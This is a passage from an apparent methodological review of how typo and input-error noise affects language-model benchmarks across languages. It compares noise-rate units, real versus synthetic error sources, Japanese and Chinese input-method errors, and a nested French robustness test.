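Some tasks are much more sensitive to typos than others, so the tasks missing from the table affect the language averages. Bengali's average leaves out XNLI, the most robust task, and Greek's leaves out mathematics, the most sensitive.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that typos cost every language exactly 1 point on XNLI, 5 on Belebele, 4 on MMMLU, 7 on MGSM and 3 on Flores200. All eight languages are then equally robust, but their averages differ:

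| Language | Tasks in the average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| English | all five | 4.0 |
| Russian | all but MMMLU | 4.0 |
| Bengali | all but XNLI | 4.75 |
| Greek | XNLI, Belebele, Flores200 | 3.0 |

Bengali and Greek lose exactly the same on every task they share, although Bengali seems nearly 60% more fragile overall. Qwen's loss of 17.5% in Bengali is much too large for the task mix to explain, but the task mix could explain much of Greek's good results. The simplest fix is to average only over Belebele and Flores200, the two tasks that all eight languages have.

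Even where the languages share a task, the questions may differ. MGSM has no Arabic or Hindi version, so the researchers took 250 problems for each language from separate translations of GSM8K. Different translators worked on these, and some of the problems may be harder. Arabic and Hindi are both in the more fragile half of the table.

Adding translation scores to the average creates two further difficulties. The first is that a translation score, unlike accuracy, doesn't count right and wrong answers. A loss of 3 points on Belebele means the model got 27 more of the 900 questions wrong. The same loss on Flores200 might mean that nearly every translation became slightly worse, or that a few became useless. Averaging the two scores treats these losses as equally harmful, and there is no particular reason they should be.

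The other difficulty is that half of the translation items have their typos in English, because the model is translating from English into the other language. If the Hindi average includes both directions, as the description of the table suggests, part of Hindi's loss reflects how well models read English with typos. This would make the languages look more alike in robustness than they are.

The researchers found that typos reduce translation quality less when models translate from English than when they translate into it, most noticeably with Armenian and Georgian. This fits the idea that models handle typos better in English than in languages where they perform less well. But the direction also changes the output language. If a model translates poorly into Armenian even from clean English, typos have less room to lower the quality, which will also keep the measured loss small.

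### Ten percent of words, characters or tokens

The nominal typo rate was the same share of words in all twelve languages, but languages use different numbers of words to express the same meaning. Georgian and Tamil often use a suffix where English uses a separate word, so a 20-word English sentence might have a 13-word translation. At a rate of 10%, the English sentence receives two typos. The translation should receive 1.3, which MulTypo rounds to one, so the same message contains half as many errors.

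Hindi XNLI items, by contrast, are longer than the English ones, so the same typo rate per word gives them about 15% more typos.

Researchers could instead set the rate per character, per token or per sentence. In the next table, the English sentence has 20 words, 100 letters and 25 tokens. Its translation has 13 words and 100 letters, but 40 tokens because the tokenizer splits its words into smaller pieces. Each rate gives the English sentence two typos.

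| Unit | Rate | Typos in English | Typos in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Characters | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens | 8% | 2 | 3 |
| Sentence | 2 per sentence | 2 | 2 |

The translation receives anywhere from one typo to three, depending on a choice that many readers of the results would never notice.

A typo rate per word is suitable for measuring how well a model performs when a given share of words is unfamiliar. But it gives languages with long words fewer typos per character, and it leaves more of the message intact in some languages than in others.

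A rate per character is closer to real typing than a rate per word, since every keystroke is a chance to make a mistake. It damages long words more often, so languages with many long words have a larger share of their words damaged. Heigold and colleagues used character rates in their German experiments and estimated that, with six-letter words, changing 10% of characters puts a typo in about every second word. The same percentage therefore damages far more words when applied per character than per word. The script also matters, because a Korean character is a block of several letters. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* shows the effect in a test that scrambles letters inside words, which only works on words of four or more characters. Korean had fewer such words than the other languages in the test, so it received less noise.

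Setting the typo rate per token, as Jain and colleagues do in their tests, adds the most typos to languages that the tokenizer splits into the smallest pieces. Models tend to know these languages least well, so a per-token rate would exaggerate how sensitive they are to typos in them. It also gives models with different tokenizers different amounts of noise on the same sentence, which is a drawback when comparing models, since they could otherwise easily be tested on identical text.

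Adding a fixed number of typos per sentence gives every translation of an item the same number of errors. This works well for parallel test sets, but it harms short items more than long ones. Two typos may make a four-word question impossible to understand, but they hardly affect a long passage.

No unit of noise guarantees that equal rates change the model's input by the same amount. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared two kinds of noise at matched rates, replacing random characters and deleting whole words. They found that replacing characters changed four to ten times as many tokens as deleting words. They attribute the difference to the way tokenizers split misspelled words, since deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged.

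Some of that difference probably comes from the units. If each character has a 10% chance of replacement, the chance that a five-letter word contains at least one error is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Character noise affects about four times as many words as deleting 10% of words does, even before the tokenizer has any effect.

The amount of splitting also depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split words into small pieces. In a multilingual model, common English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages are more often split. A typo might therefore disturb English more than other languages, but the ranking shows the opposite. Either the effect is small or models have learned to compensate for it in English, where they have been trained on the most misspellings.

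Adjusting the noise until every language has the same number of changed tokens does not ensure that meaning is damaged equally. Tao and colleagues found that when they equalised the change in tokens, removing an important word still altered a model's internal representation of a sentence more than misspelling it did.

A practical solution is to set the typo rate in one unit, then report the share of words and characters with errors, the typos per item and the change in token count for the same text. Readers can then see whether a language whose performance dropped more also received more noise by any of these measures.

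### MulTypo, WikiTypo and random edits compared

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the source of the typos matters, using the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. At a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8 on mathematics with MulTypo, 16.4 with errors from WikiTypo and 12.0 with the random baseline. The 27-point gap between MulTypo and random edits is about twice the average loss of the Qwen models on this task when MulTypo's typo rate rose from zero to 70%.

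Random edits did not differ significantly from MulTypo on XNLI or MMMLU at any typo rate. They did significantly more harm on Belebele and mathematics at all three rates, but on translation only at 70%.

The researchers suggest that MulTypo is milder because its typos resemble real ones, which appear in models' training text. But WikiTypo's errors are real, and they hurt performance on mathematics almost as much as random edits did, so familiarity alone can't explain the results.

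Numbers could be a large part of the explanation. MulTypo never changes digits or number words. The paper describes the random baseline as making the same four edits without the keyboard constraints, so it is unclear whether the baseline also skipped numbers. WikiTypo's conditions do not protect numbers, and they would allow single edits such as "four" to "for", "seven" to "even" or "nine" to "none". If the random baseline and WikiTypo changed numbers, the model was solving different problems, and an answer that was correct for the altered text could be marked wrong.

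Random edits also did more harm than MulTypo on Belebele, where changed numbers would matter much less because most questions are about the content of a passage. So something else about MulTypo must make it less harmful. It always keeps the first letter of a word, which is a strong clue to what the word is. It also sometimes puts several typos in the same word, so it damages fewer words than a random generator that spreads its typos evenly at the same nominal rate. WikiTypo errors have the further problem that some turn one correct word into another, leaving no sign of a mistake.

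A fairer test would have all three generators add one typo to each of the same words and leave numbers unchanged. Any remaining gap, out of the original 27 points, would then be due to the kind of typo. Running the same test in several languages would show whether English still loses least when the errors come from Wikipedia.

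## Errors people really make: learner texts, typing logs, and Japanese and Chinese input

Researchers comparing languages can add the same amount of noise to each one, or the kind and amount of noise that people writing in each language really produce. The first approach, equal damage, measures how well a model copes with errors in a language. The second, natural damage, measures how much accuracy users of that language lose in practice.

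The two can rank languages in opposite orders. In this invented example, loss grows in proportion to the typo rate:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a typo rate of 10% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Share of words that users mistype | 8% | 4% |
| Loss for users | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |

The model handles damaged text better in language A than in B, but its performance drops more for people who write in A because they make twice as many errors. Developers should start with B if they want to improve how the model handles errors, and with A if they want to help the users who are most affected, perhaps by correcting their typos before the text reaches the model.

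The Wikipedia and MulTypo studies both aimed to damage text equally across languages. WikiTypo's errors came from real people, but the researchers set the same target error rate of 20% for every language.

### Error profiles from corrected texts

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) estimates natural errors from texts that annotators had corrected by hand. Its program, KaziText, sorts the corrections into eight kinds: accents, capital letters, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common substitutions such as "a" for "the". It then counts how often a group of writers makes each kind of error to produce what the paper calls a profile.

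The program first draws a random error rate for each sentence, because some real sentences contain far more errors than others. (MulTypo gives every sentence roughly the same share.) The program then adds errors in the proportions of the profile. To make the text noisier without changing the mix of errors, the researchers multiply all the probabilities by the same factor.

The corrected texts also show how many errors people make. The rates below are shares of words and punctuation marks that needed correction:

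| Language | Writers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | Native students | 4.7% |
| English | Learners (three collections) | 6.6%, 11.5% and 11.7% |
| Czech | Native students | 5.8% |
| Czech | People in web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech | Romani children and teenagers | 20.3% |
| Czech | Learners | 22.1% |
| German | Learners | 16.8% |
| Russian | Learners and people who grew up with Russian at home | 6.4% |

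The choice of writers matters more here than the choice of language. Native students make errors at similar rates in English and Czech, while rates within Czech differ almost fourfold between groups of writers. Learners of Czech also made over three times as many errors as the Russian group, but this may be because the Russian group was more advanced or its annotators more lenient, not because Czech is harder to write. A study that uses natural errors to compare languages therefore needs similar writers doing similar kinds of writing, or it will measure differences between the groups instead of the languages.

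The researchers tested grammatical analysis in all four languages, name recognition in English, German and Czech, reading comprehension in English and Czech, translation from Czech into English, and four other tasks in English. The systems predate today's chatbots, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Performance fell roughly linearly as the share of edited words rose to 30%, and the decline was similar for profiles with different mixes of errors. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix. This supports dividing the performance loss by the error rate, at least at moderate rates, although the XNLI results with WikiTypo errors suggested that the loss may grow somewhat faster than the error rate.

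Errors affected some tasks much more than others. On text with Czech learners' errors, the lemmatizer, which finds each word's dictionary form, made 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text, and the part-of-speech tagger made 8 times as many. The lemmatizer has to get every letter right, whereas the tagger can often still identify a misspelled noun as a noun.

Some kinds of error also matter more in one language than in another. When the researchers removed all capital letters, name recognition fell by more than 30 points in both English and Czech but by only 9 in German. They attribute this to German capitalising all nouns, which makes a capital letter a weaker sign that a word is a name. The same edit removes more useful information in English, so a larger loss there would not show that the model handles damaged English badly.

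Náplava and colleagues also measured how real rather than generated errors affect translation, using 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation website. They compared translations of the originals with translations of hand-corrected versions. The standard translation system scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals, a loss of 7.6 points. A version trained partly on KaziText errors lost only 3.5 points. Almost all of this improvement came from a higher score on the originals (47.0), as its score on the corrected sentences fell by only 0.4.

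This is probably the best way to measure what users lose, because nobody has to guess which errors they make or how often. But it requires a lot of human correction, and it makes languages hard to compare, because users of different languages write different sentences and the items are no longer translations of each other.

### Typing logs and benchmark rates

Researchers have also recorded typing itself on a large scale. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded the keystrokes of 168,000 volunteers as they copied sentences on computer keyboards. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on phones with 37,000 volunteers. Both studies recruited volunteers through a typing-test website, whose visitors may well type better than most people.

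Logs of this kind include the slips that people notice and delete, which makes them useful for learning how typos happen. For example, Dhakal and colleagues found that people surprisingly often press the next key before releasing the previous one, which could plausibly lead to transposed letters. But a model receives only the errors that remain when the user presses "send". Copying a sentence also differs from writing one, since the correct spelling is on the screen. Vertanen and Kristensson (2019), in *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices*, avoided this problem by collecting web text that people had written on their phones, including 341,000 sentences from iPhones.

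Typing researchers usually count errors per character, while MulTypo counts damaged words. If errors fall independently on the letters of five-letter words, the usual benchmark rates of 10%, 40% and 70% of words correspond to about 2%, 10% and 21% of characters. At the highest rate, a typist would leave more than one in five characters wrong.

The corrected texts allow a more direct comparison. An error rate of 10% is about twice that of native students in English or Czech. The students' rate for typos alone must be lower, because those figures include grammar and punctuation errors. However, 10% is not extreme for learners or for informal writing online. Rates of 40% and 70% are far above those of every group in the table. Benchmarks at these rates can still show how a model fails under heavy noise, but they are of little use for estimating how much performance drops for ordinary users.

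### Realistic noise in different languages

Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried to set a realistic error rate for each language separately. They added errors from Wikipedia's edit history to requests for flight information, and experts in each language judged how realistic the results were, imagining a user who was in a hurry, careless or not a native speaker. Each expert first rated 45 requests, 15 at each of three nominal rates (5%, 10% and 20%), and then 60 more at the rate that had seemed most realistic.

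| Language | Chosen nominal rate | Requests judged realistic |
|---|---|---|
| German | 20% | 94.5% |
| French | 10% | 95.4% |
| Spanish | 10% | 96.9% |
| Hindi | 5% | 95.4% |
| Japanese | 10% | 92.3% |
| Chinese | 10% | 86.2% |

The researchers dropped Japanese and Chinese because they fell short of 95%, but kept German, which only just missed it. The differences between the chosen rates are also less certain than they look. With 15 requests at each rate, one odd sentence changes the result by 7 percentage points, and one expert may be stricter than another.

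The experts also listed ordinary typos and misspellings in several languages, but many other kinds of error in only a few. French and German had wrong prepositions, and Spanish and Hindi had missing or wrong accents and vowel signs. Hindi also had joined characters that were split, as when स्कूल (school) became सकउल. Only Chinese had words replaced by others with the same pronunciation, and only Japanese had errors in converting sounds to characters.

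This last finding partly reflects how the researchers collected the errors. Changing one character in Chinese or Japanese often produces an unrelated word, so they could not use small edits to identify misspellings. Instead, they looked specifically for homophones and synonyms in Chinese and for conversion errors in Japanese.

The models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are old, but their results show how different noise rates complicate a comparison. When labeling details such as cities and dates in the flight requests, XLM-RoBERTa lost 7.1 points in German and 4.7 in Hindi. German users therefore seem to lose more, if the chosen rates are realistic. But the German text had a higher nominal rate, so it is unclear which language would lose more at equal rates. Every request received at least one error, so a twelve-word request had one damaged word in Hindi and one or two in German. The German loss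 per damaged word could be between 3.6 and 7.1 points, depending on how many requests received two errors.

On XNLI, all languages had the same nominal noise rate of 5%. XLM-RoBERTa lost 3.9 points in English, 3.8 in German, and between 2.2 and 2.4 in Spanish, French and Turkish, but gained 0.6 in Hindi. mBERT also lost the most in English. These results agree with the later WikiTypo study but don't independently confirm it, because both studies used these two models, XNLI and errors from Wikipedia. Cooper Stickland and colleagues also trained the models on the task only in English, which raised the clean English score and left more room for it to fall.

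### How Japanese and Chinese typing errors arise

A Japanese typist who wants to write 参加 (participation) usually enters its sound, *sanka*, in Latin letters. The input method then offers words with that pronunciation, and the typist picks one. The typist may pick the wrong word, such as 酸化 (oxidation), or may press the keys in the wrong order and enter *sanak*, which the input method converts to the meaningless 三亜k.

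Chinese typists commonly use pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, and many save time by entering only the first letter of each syllable. *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typist who correctly entered *yjl* for 要尽力 (must do one's best) but got 药剂量 (drug dosage), which has the same initials but none of the intended characters.

Errors like these often produce valid words, which a check for nonexistent words will miss. English has similar errors, such as "form" for "from", and autocorrection on phones can add more when it replaces a misspelling with the wrong word. But MulTypo's four edits mostly produce misspellings, and the program does not cover Chinese.

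Si and colleagues collected real errors by asking people to retype the questions from four Chinese tests. Three people retyped each question, using three different input methods. They had to type at least about 40 characters per minute and could not correct their mistakes. As a result, between 17% and 19% of characters were wrong on average. These are the kinds of errors people naturally make, but at a much higher rate than most people would leave in a message.

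In a sample of 240 inputs from six typists, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word and 44% from entering the wrong pinyin. Two raters then compared 160 pairs of sentences, each pairing a typist's version with one in which a program had replaced single characters with homophones. They found the typist's version more plausible 87.5% of the time. One reason is that people tend to get a whole word wrong, while the program often changed only half of it.

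The models in this study are also old. On reading comprehension, where only the question had errors, RoBERTa-wwm fell from 69.8% to 60.8% and MacBERT from 67.7% to 56.7%. Translation into English fell from 23.2 to 16.4 BLEU. Running the questions through commercial correction software first made almost no difference to reading comprehension.

The size of the loss also depends on how the researchers combined the three typists' versions. RoBERTa-wwm's loss of 9 points is an average over all three. When Si and colleagues instead counted a question as correct only if the model answered all three versions correctly, the loss was 23 points.

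The fourth test shows how an average can hide the effects of noise. The model reads two questions from bank customers and decides whether they mean the same thing. With noisy input, RoBERTa-wwm's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 42.8% on pairs with the same meaning, but rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on pairs with different meanings. The researchers suggest that the model treated shared words as a sign of shared meaning, so it answered "different" more often when errors left fewer shared words. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, overall accuracy would fall by only 10 points, even though the model had become much worse at recognising matching questions.

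### Five kinds of error in Japanese

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* covers newer models and measures five kinds of simulated error separately. The researchers tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, most of them built or adapted for Japanese. They used 128 four-option questions from each of three tests: JMMLU (academic subjects), JCommonsenseQA (common sense) and JamC-QA (knowledge about Japan). They added no errors to the answer options or solved examples.

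Average accuracy on the clean questions was 60.9%.

| Error type | Example | Text that can receive it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed keys | 参加 (participation) → 三亜k | Japanese words | 4.7 points |
| Replaced key | 乗せる (place on) → の節 (phrase) | Japanese words | 6.7 points |
| Wrong homophone | 参加 → 酸化 (oxidation) | Words on a prepared list | 0.4 points |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | minecraft → みねcらft | Words in Latin letters | 0.0 points |
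| Wide letters and digits | AI → ＡＩ | Latin letters and digits | −0.1 points |

The researchers conclude that models are vulnerable to the first two kinds and fairly robust to the others. They suggest that when a homophone replaces the intended word, the rest of the question usually makes the meaning clear. One model still answered correctly when a question about game consoles had "original sin" in place of "currently" (both are pronounced *genzai*).

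But homophone errors may also have done little harm because there were few of them. The nominal 10% rate applied only to words or characters that could receive each error, so a question with no words on the homophone list would stay clean, as would one without Latin letters in the test of English words. On JCommonsenseQA, homophone errors changed none of the eleven models' scores by more than one question out of 128, which suggests that most of these questions had no homophone errors. The study does not report how many words changed, so its ranking of error types does not separate how harmful each error is from how often it occurred.

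The losses from transposed and replaced keys are too large to be chance, since every model lost accuracy from both. Small differences are less reliable. The reinforcement-trained version of GPT-OSS-Swallow scored 70.3% on clean text and 74.0% with wide letters and digits, which should not make questions easier. This 3.7-point gain from an almost invisible change suggests how much scores can vary by chance, which a second run on the clean text would have measured directly.

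Losses also varied between the tests. Transposed and replaced keys lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on JCommonsenseQA, but by only about 1 to 4 on the other two (calculated from the scores of the individual models). JCommonsenseQA had by far the highest clean accuracy, at 84.7%, so its score had the most room to fall. Its questions are also short, and each received at least one error, so a larger share of the text was damaged.

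Users are probably least likely to send the most harmful errors. A typist who sees 三亜k will usually notice it and retype it, while 酸化 looks like normal Japanese. A study of natural errors would therefore need many more homophones and fewer garbled words than a test that applies every error type at the same nominal rate.

### What counts as an equal rate

Comparing these errors with alphabetic typos requires a common unit, and the obvious candidates disagree:

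| Error | Keystroke errors | Words damaged | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| further → furhter | 1 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 参加 → 三亜k | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2, and 1 added |
| 参加 → 酸化 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 要尽力 → 药剂量 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 of 3 |

Counting errors by keystroke is the natural way to compare typists, but it misses every error made in choosing a word. Counting by character makes a Japanese or Chinese error look several times as large as an English one, because a character carries much more meaning than a letter. READIN's error rate of 17% to 19% of characters is therefore not comparable with the same rate in English.

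The share of words damaged is probably the best measure for keeping damage equal, since each of these errors affects one word or a short phrase. But Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so the count depends on the program that divides the text into words. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting one error in each question, if the questions are translations of each other.

Comparisons between languages should also use the same kind of error. Choosing the wrong Japanese homophone is more like typing "form" for "from" than typing "furhter" for "further", because the result is a valid word and doesn't look like a mistake. A fair test would compare valid but wrong words in both languages, and separately compare misspelled or garbled words. It would also measure how often native readers can recover the intended meaning.

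Another option is to equalise the typing conditions instead of the errors. People could retype the same questions in each language, with the same time limit and the same freedom to correct themselves, and the test would use the text they typed. Differences in the number and kind of errors would be part of the result. This would measure the damage done by the errors people naturally make in each language, provided that the typists are equally skilled and the conditions resemble ordinary use.

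### Second-language English with typos

Real text often has several kinds of problem at once. English in particular has many second-language users, whose writing may contain both unusual grammar and typos. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) models such writers by adding spelling errors to prompts with simplified or unidiomatic phrases.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the losses from learner-style English and from typos add up when a prompt contains both. They used the program Trans-EnV to rewrite English prompts in the style of beginners with eight first languages, including Arabic, French and Mandarin. They then added MulTypo errors to both the standard and rewritten prompts.

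The table shows the accuracy lost on MMLU, in percentage points, at a typo rate of 70%, averaged over the eight learner styles. The losses are calculated from the accuracies in the study's first version (April 2026).

| Model | Learner style alone | Typos alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
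| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.7 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 27.0 |

For three of the models, the combined loss is close to the sum of the separate losses. The researchers report that losses on MMLU overlap, with a large gap between the sum and the combined loss in both LLaMA and GPT-5.2. The accuracies support this for LLaMA but not for GPT-5.2, whose average gap is about 11 points in the April text but roughly zero when calculated from the accuracies.

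The LLaMA result also depends heavily on the model's clean accuracy of 69.2%. A typo rate of 10% lowers this by 10.5 points, compared with 2.0 or less in the other models. On learner-style prompts, the same typo rate lowers LLaMA's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that one kind of noise does less damage when the other is already present. But a clean score that was too high would produce the same pattern, because it counts twice in the sum of the two separate losses and only once in the combined loss. If it were 10 points too high, the gap between the sum and the combined loss would really be about 3 points instead of 13. Rerunning the clean test would show whether the score is too high.

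On mathematics, the losses were also close to additive on average. Results varied more on open-ended tasks. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more from the combination than the sum of their losses from the two parts.

Whether learner style or typos do more harm depends on the task. On MMLU, learner style lowered GPT-5.2's score three times as much as the heaviest typos did. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, typos did more harm. Learner style lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14.1 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.6, while the heaviest typos lowered both scores by much more.

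These losses may be partly due to the rewriting program. On MMLU, French-style prompts did best and Arabic- and Spanish-style prompts were among the worst in all four models. This could mean Arabic and Spanish speakers' English is harder for models, or that the program removes more of the question when it imitates them. A revised version of the study acknowledges that combined losses may partly reflect changes to the task. Sentences written by real learners, paired with corrected versions as in the Czech translation test, would give a better estimate of what these users lose.

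## One French question at three levels of damage

Yu and colleagues built a French test with a clean, a lightly damaged and a heavily damaged version of every question. They control the amount of damage closely and check that the right answer stays right, so the design would also suit a comparison of several languages, although this test covers only one.

The seven tasks are rating product reviews, textual inference (as in XNLI), reading comprehension, continuing a text, mathematics, moral judgments, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers took 200 questions from each task for each of three kinds of error, for a total of 4,200. Each question has three versions, which makes 12,600 versions. They set aside a fifth of the questions to adjust the models' probabilities, so the results come from the other 3,360.

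### Why the heavy version keeps the light version's errors

The heavy version of a question contains every error in the light version and damages at least one more word. In one mathematics question, *sous-groupe* (subgroup) becomes *sous-groume* in the light version. The heavy version has the same typo, and *tous* (all) also becomes *touq* and *cosets* becomes *cosfts*.

If a program chose the errors for each version separately, the light version might damage the one word the question depends on, while the heavy version damaged three unimportant ones. The difference between the two scores would reflect luck as well as the typo rate. This luck averages out over many questions, but it makes the results less precise. When the versions are nested, any change in score between the light and heavy versions comes from the added errors. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether MulTypo's higher rates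 keep the typos from the lower ones.

Nesting requires questions with enough words to damage twice, and Yu and colleagues left out shorter ones. If a question in a parallel test set is too short in one language, it should be dropped in every language so that they all keep the same items.

### Three kinds of error at unequal rates

| Error | Example | Words damaged, light | Words damaged, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
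| Missing apostrophe | l'étui (the case) → létui | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Missing accent | résultant (resulting) → resultant | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Keyboard typo | sous-groupe → sous-groume | 5.0% | 10.1% |

These realised rates are very close to the nominal 2.5%, 5% and 10%, partly because of how the program rounds. If a question should receive 1.5 errors, it receives one or two at random, so the average is still 1.5.

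Each keyboard typo replaces a letter with the character on a neighbouring key on AZERTY, the standard French layout. The typos never affect a word's first letter or a word of fewer than four letters. Real typos in French may be more varied. In *Typing expertise in a large student population* (Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues, 2022), 41% of the 1,301 French students surveyed said they regularly used a layout other than standard AZERTY.

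In the heavy versions, keyboard typos lowered all six models' accuracy more than the other errors did, by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. But the heavy versions with typos have twice as many damaged words as those with missing apostrophes, because few French words have an apostrophe. It is fairer to compare the light versions with typos with the heavy versions with missing apostrophes, since both have errors in about 5% of words. The losses below are in percentage points, calculated from the study's scores for each task. A negative number means accuracy rose.

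| Model | Apostrophes, 5% | Accents, 5% | Typos, 5% | Accents, 10% | Typos, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

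In the heavy versions, typos reduce accuracy on average more than four times as much as missing apostrophes do. When both occur at a rate of 5%, the ratio falls to about 2.4, and in the two larger Qwen models typos do less damage than missing apostrophes. Each loss has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the order within a single model is uncertain. The comparison between typos and accents is more reliable because their rates match, and at 10% typos do more damage in every model.

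Even at equal rates, the comparison is weakened by testing each type of error on its own set of questions. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 82.5% of the clean word-meaning questions in the accent set, but only 70.0% in the apostrophe set. Some of the difference between error types could therefore come from the questions. Using the same questions for all three types would solve this, though only questions with enough apostrophes, accents and long words would qualify.

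### Checking that the right answer stays right

The study has several safeguards against damage that would make the answer key wrong. The program never changes numbers, mathematical commands or the target words in the word-meaning task. It also avoids many errors that would produce a different French word. It keeps the accents on *à* (to), *où* (where) and *sûr* (sure), because without them the words would become *a* (has), *ou* (or) and *sur* (on). For keyboard typos, it uses a list of word frequencies to reject any replacement that forms another reasonably common word.

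Some collisions remain. *D'une* (of a) can still become *dune* (sand dune), for example, because the context usually makes the meaning clear.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then screened every question. Each was given all three versions, a record of the edits and the correct answer, and judged whether the damage had changed anything that mattered for the task. Three people with good French reviewed the 26 questions that Gemini had rejected or failed to assess properly, along with a random sample of 210 others. All three agreed on 98% of the damaged versions in the random sample. The researchers replaced three questions based on the reviewers' judgments and a fourth after checking its source.

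These checks are thorough, but the accuracy losses average only 1.15 points in the heavy versions, so even a few faulty questions would matter. If the three rejected questions all came from the random sample, about 1.4% of the unreviewed questions may have similar faults. If none did, a fault rate of 1% would still be compatible with the sample. However, some of the faults may have been in the original questions, and those would not necessarily add to the loss.

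The screening models were also given the correct answer, which may have made damaged questions look clearer than they were. *DecisionRobust* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which two models must answer the damaged question correctly without being given the answer. This removes questions that have become impossible, but it also removes questions that people could still answer and models could not, which makes models look more robust. Asking human readers to answer a sample of the damaged questions would avoid both problems.

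A multilingual test would need to check separately, for each language and each kind of error, whether the edits preserve meaning. For *perturber*, a collection of programs for altering text, Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether various edits preserved the meaning of English text. The model judged the meaning unchanged after 100% of layout changes, but after only 74% of edits in a word-level group that included typos and dropped words.

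Excluding collisions also makes the errors less realistic. People who type without accents write *a* for *à* and *ou* for *où*, and these are very common words. They also probably leave out most of their accents, not just those in 10% of words. *Use and variation of French diacritics on an Internet dating site* (Van Compernolle, 2010) found that accent use varied with the writer's age and gender. The small losses from missing accents therefore show that models cope well with a few harmless omissions, but they may understate the losses for some French users.

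### Probabilities as a finer measure than accuracy

The researchers read off the probability a model gave to each option's letter instead of having it write out an answer. They scaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and counted the most probable option as the answer. This involves no random choice, so a clean rerun should give almost identical results, unlike in the MulTypo study.

The probabilities also show damage that accuracy misses. Suppose a model gives the right answer of two options a probability of 90% on the clean question and 55% on the damaged one. It is correct both times, so its accuracy does not change, although the typos have brought it close to a mistake. Two common scores register the difference:

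- The negative log-likelihood is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. It rises from 0.11 to 0.60.
- The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities, counting the right answer as 1 and the others as 0. It rises from 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.45² + 0.45² ≈ 0.41.

Lower is better for both scores. Averaged over all questions, both got worse for every model in the light versions and worse still in the heavy ones. The table shows a simpler measure, the fall in the average probability of the right answer, next to the fall in accuracy, both in percentage points.

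| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy loss, light | Accuracy loss, heavy | Probability loss, light | Probability loss, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 0.77 | 1.79 | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 0.39 | 1.31 | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 0.18 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.29 |
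| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Qwen3-32B is much more robust than Qwen3-8B when measured by accuracy, but the two models are almost equally affected when measured by the probability of the right answer. In the light versions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but its negative log-likelihood and Brier score worsen by more than chance would explain.

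At these low typo rates, loss probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors. On average, doubling the errors multiplied the accuracy loss by 2.4 and the finer measure, probability loss, by 1.8. The accuracy figure suggests that each additional error does more harm than the last, but probability loss is less affected by a few lucky or unlucky answers. A nearly proportional relationship also fits the roughly linear decline that Náplava and colleagues found.

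*Signal and Noise* (2025) similarly found that, when comparing models on clean text, a score based on the probability of the correct answer distinguished real differences from random variation better than accuracy did on most benchmarks. That score is calculated per byte of the answer, which would distort comparisons between languages because a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. Using the probabilities of the option letters, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

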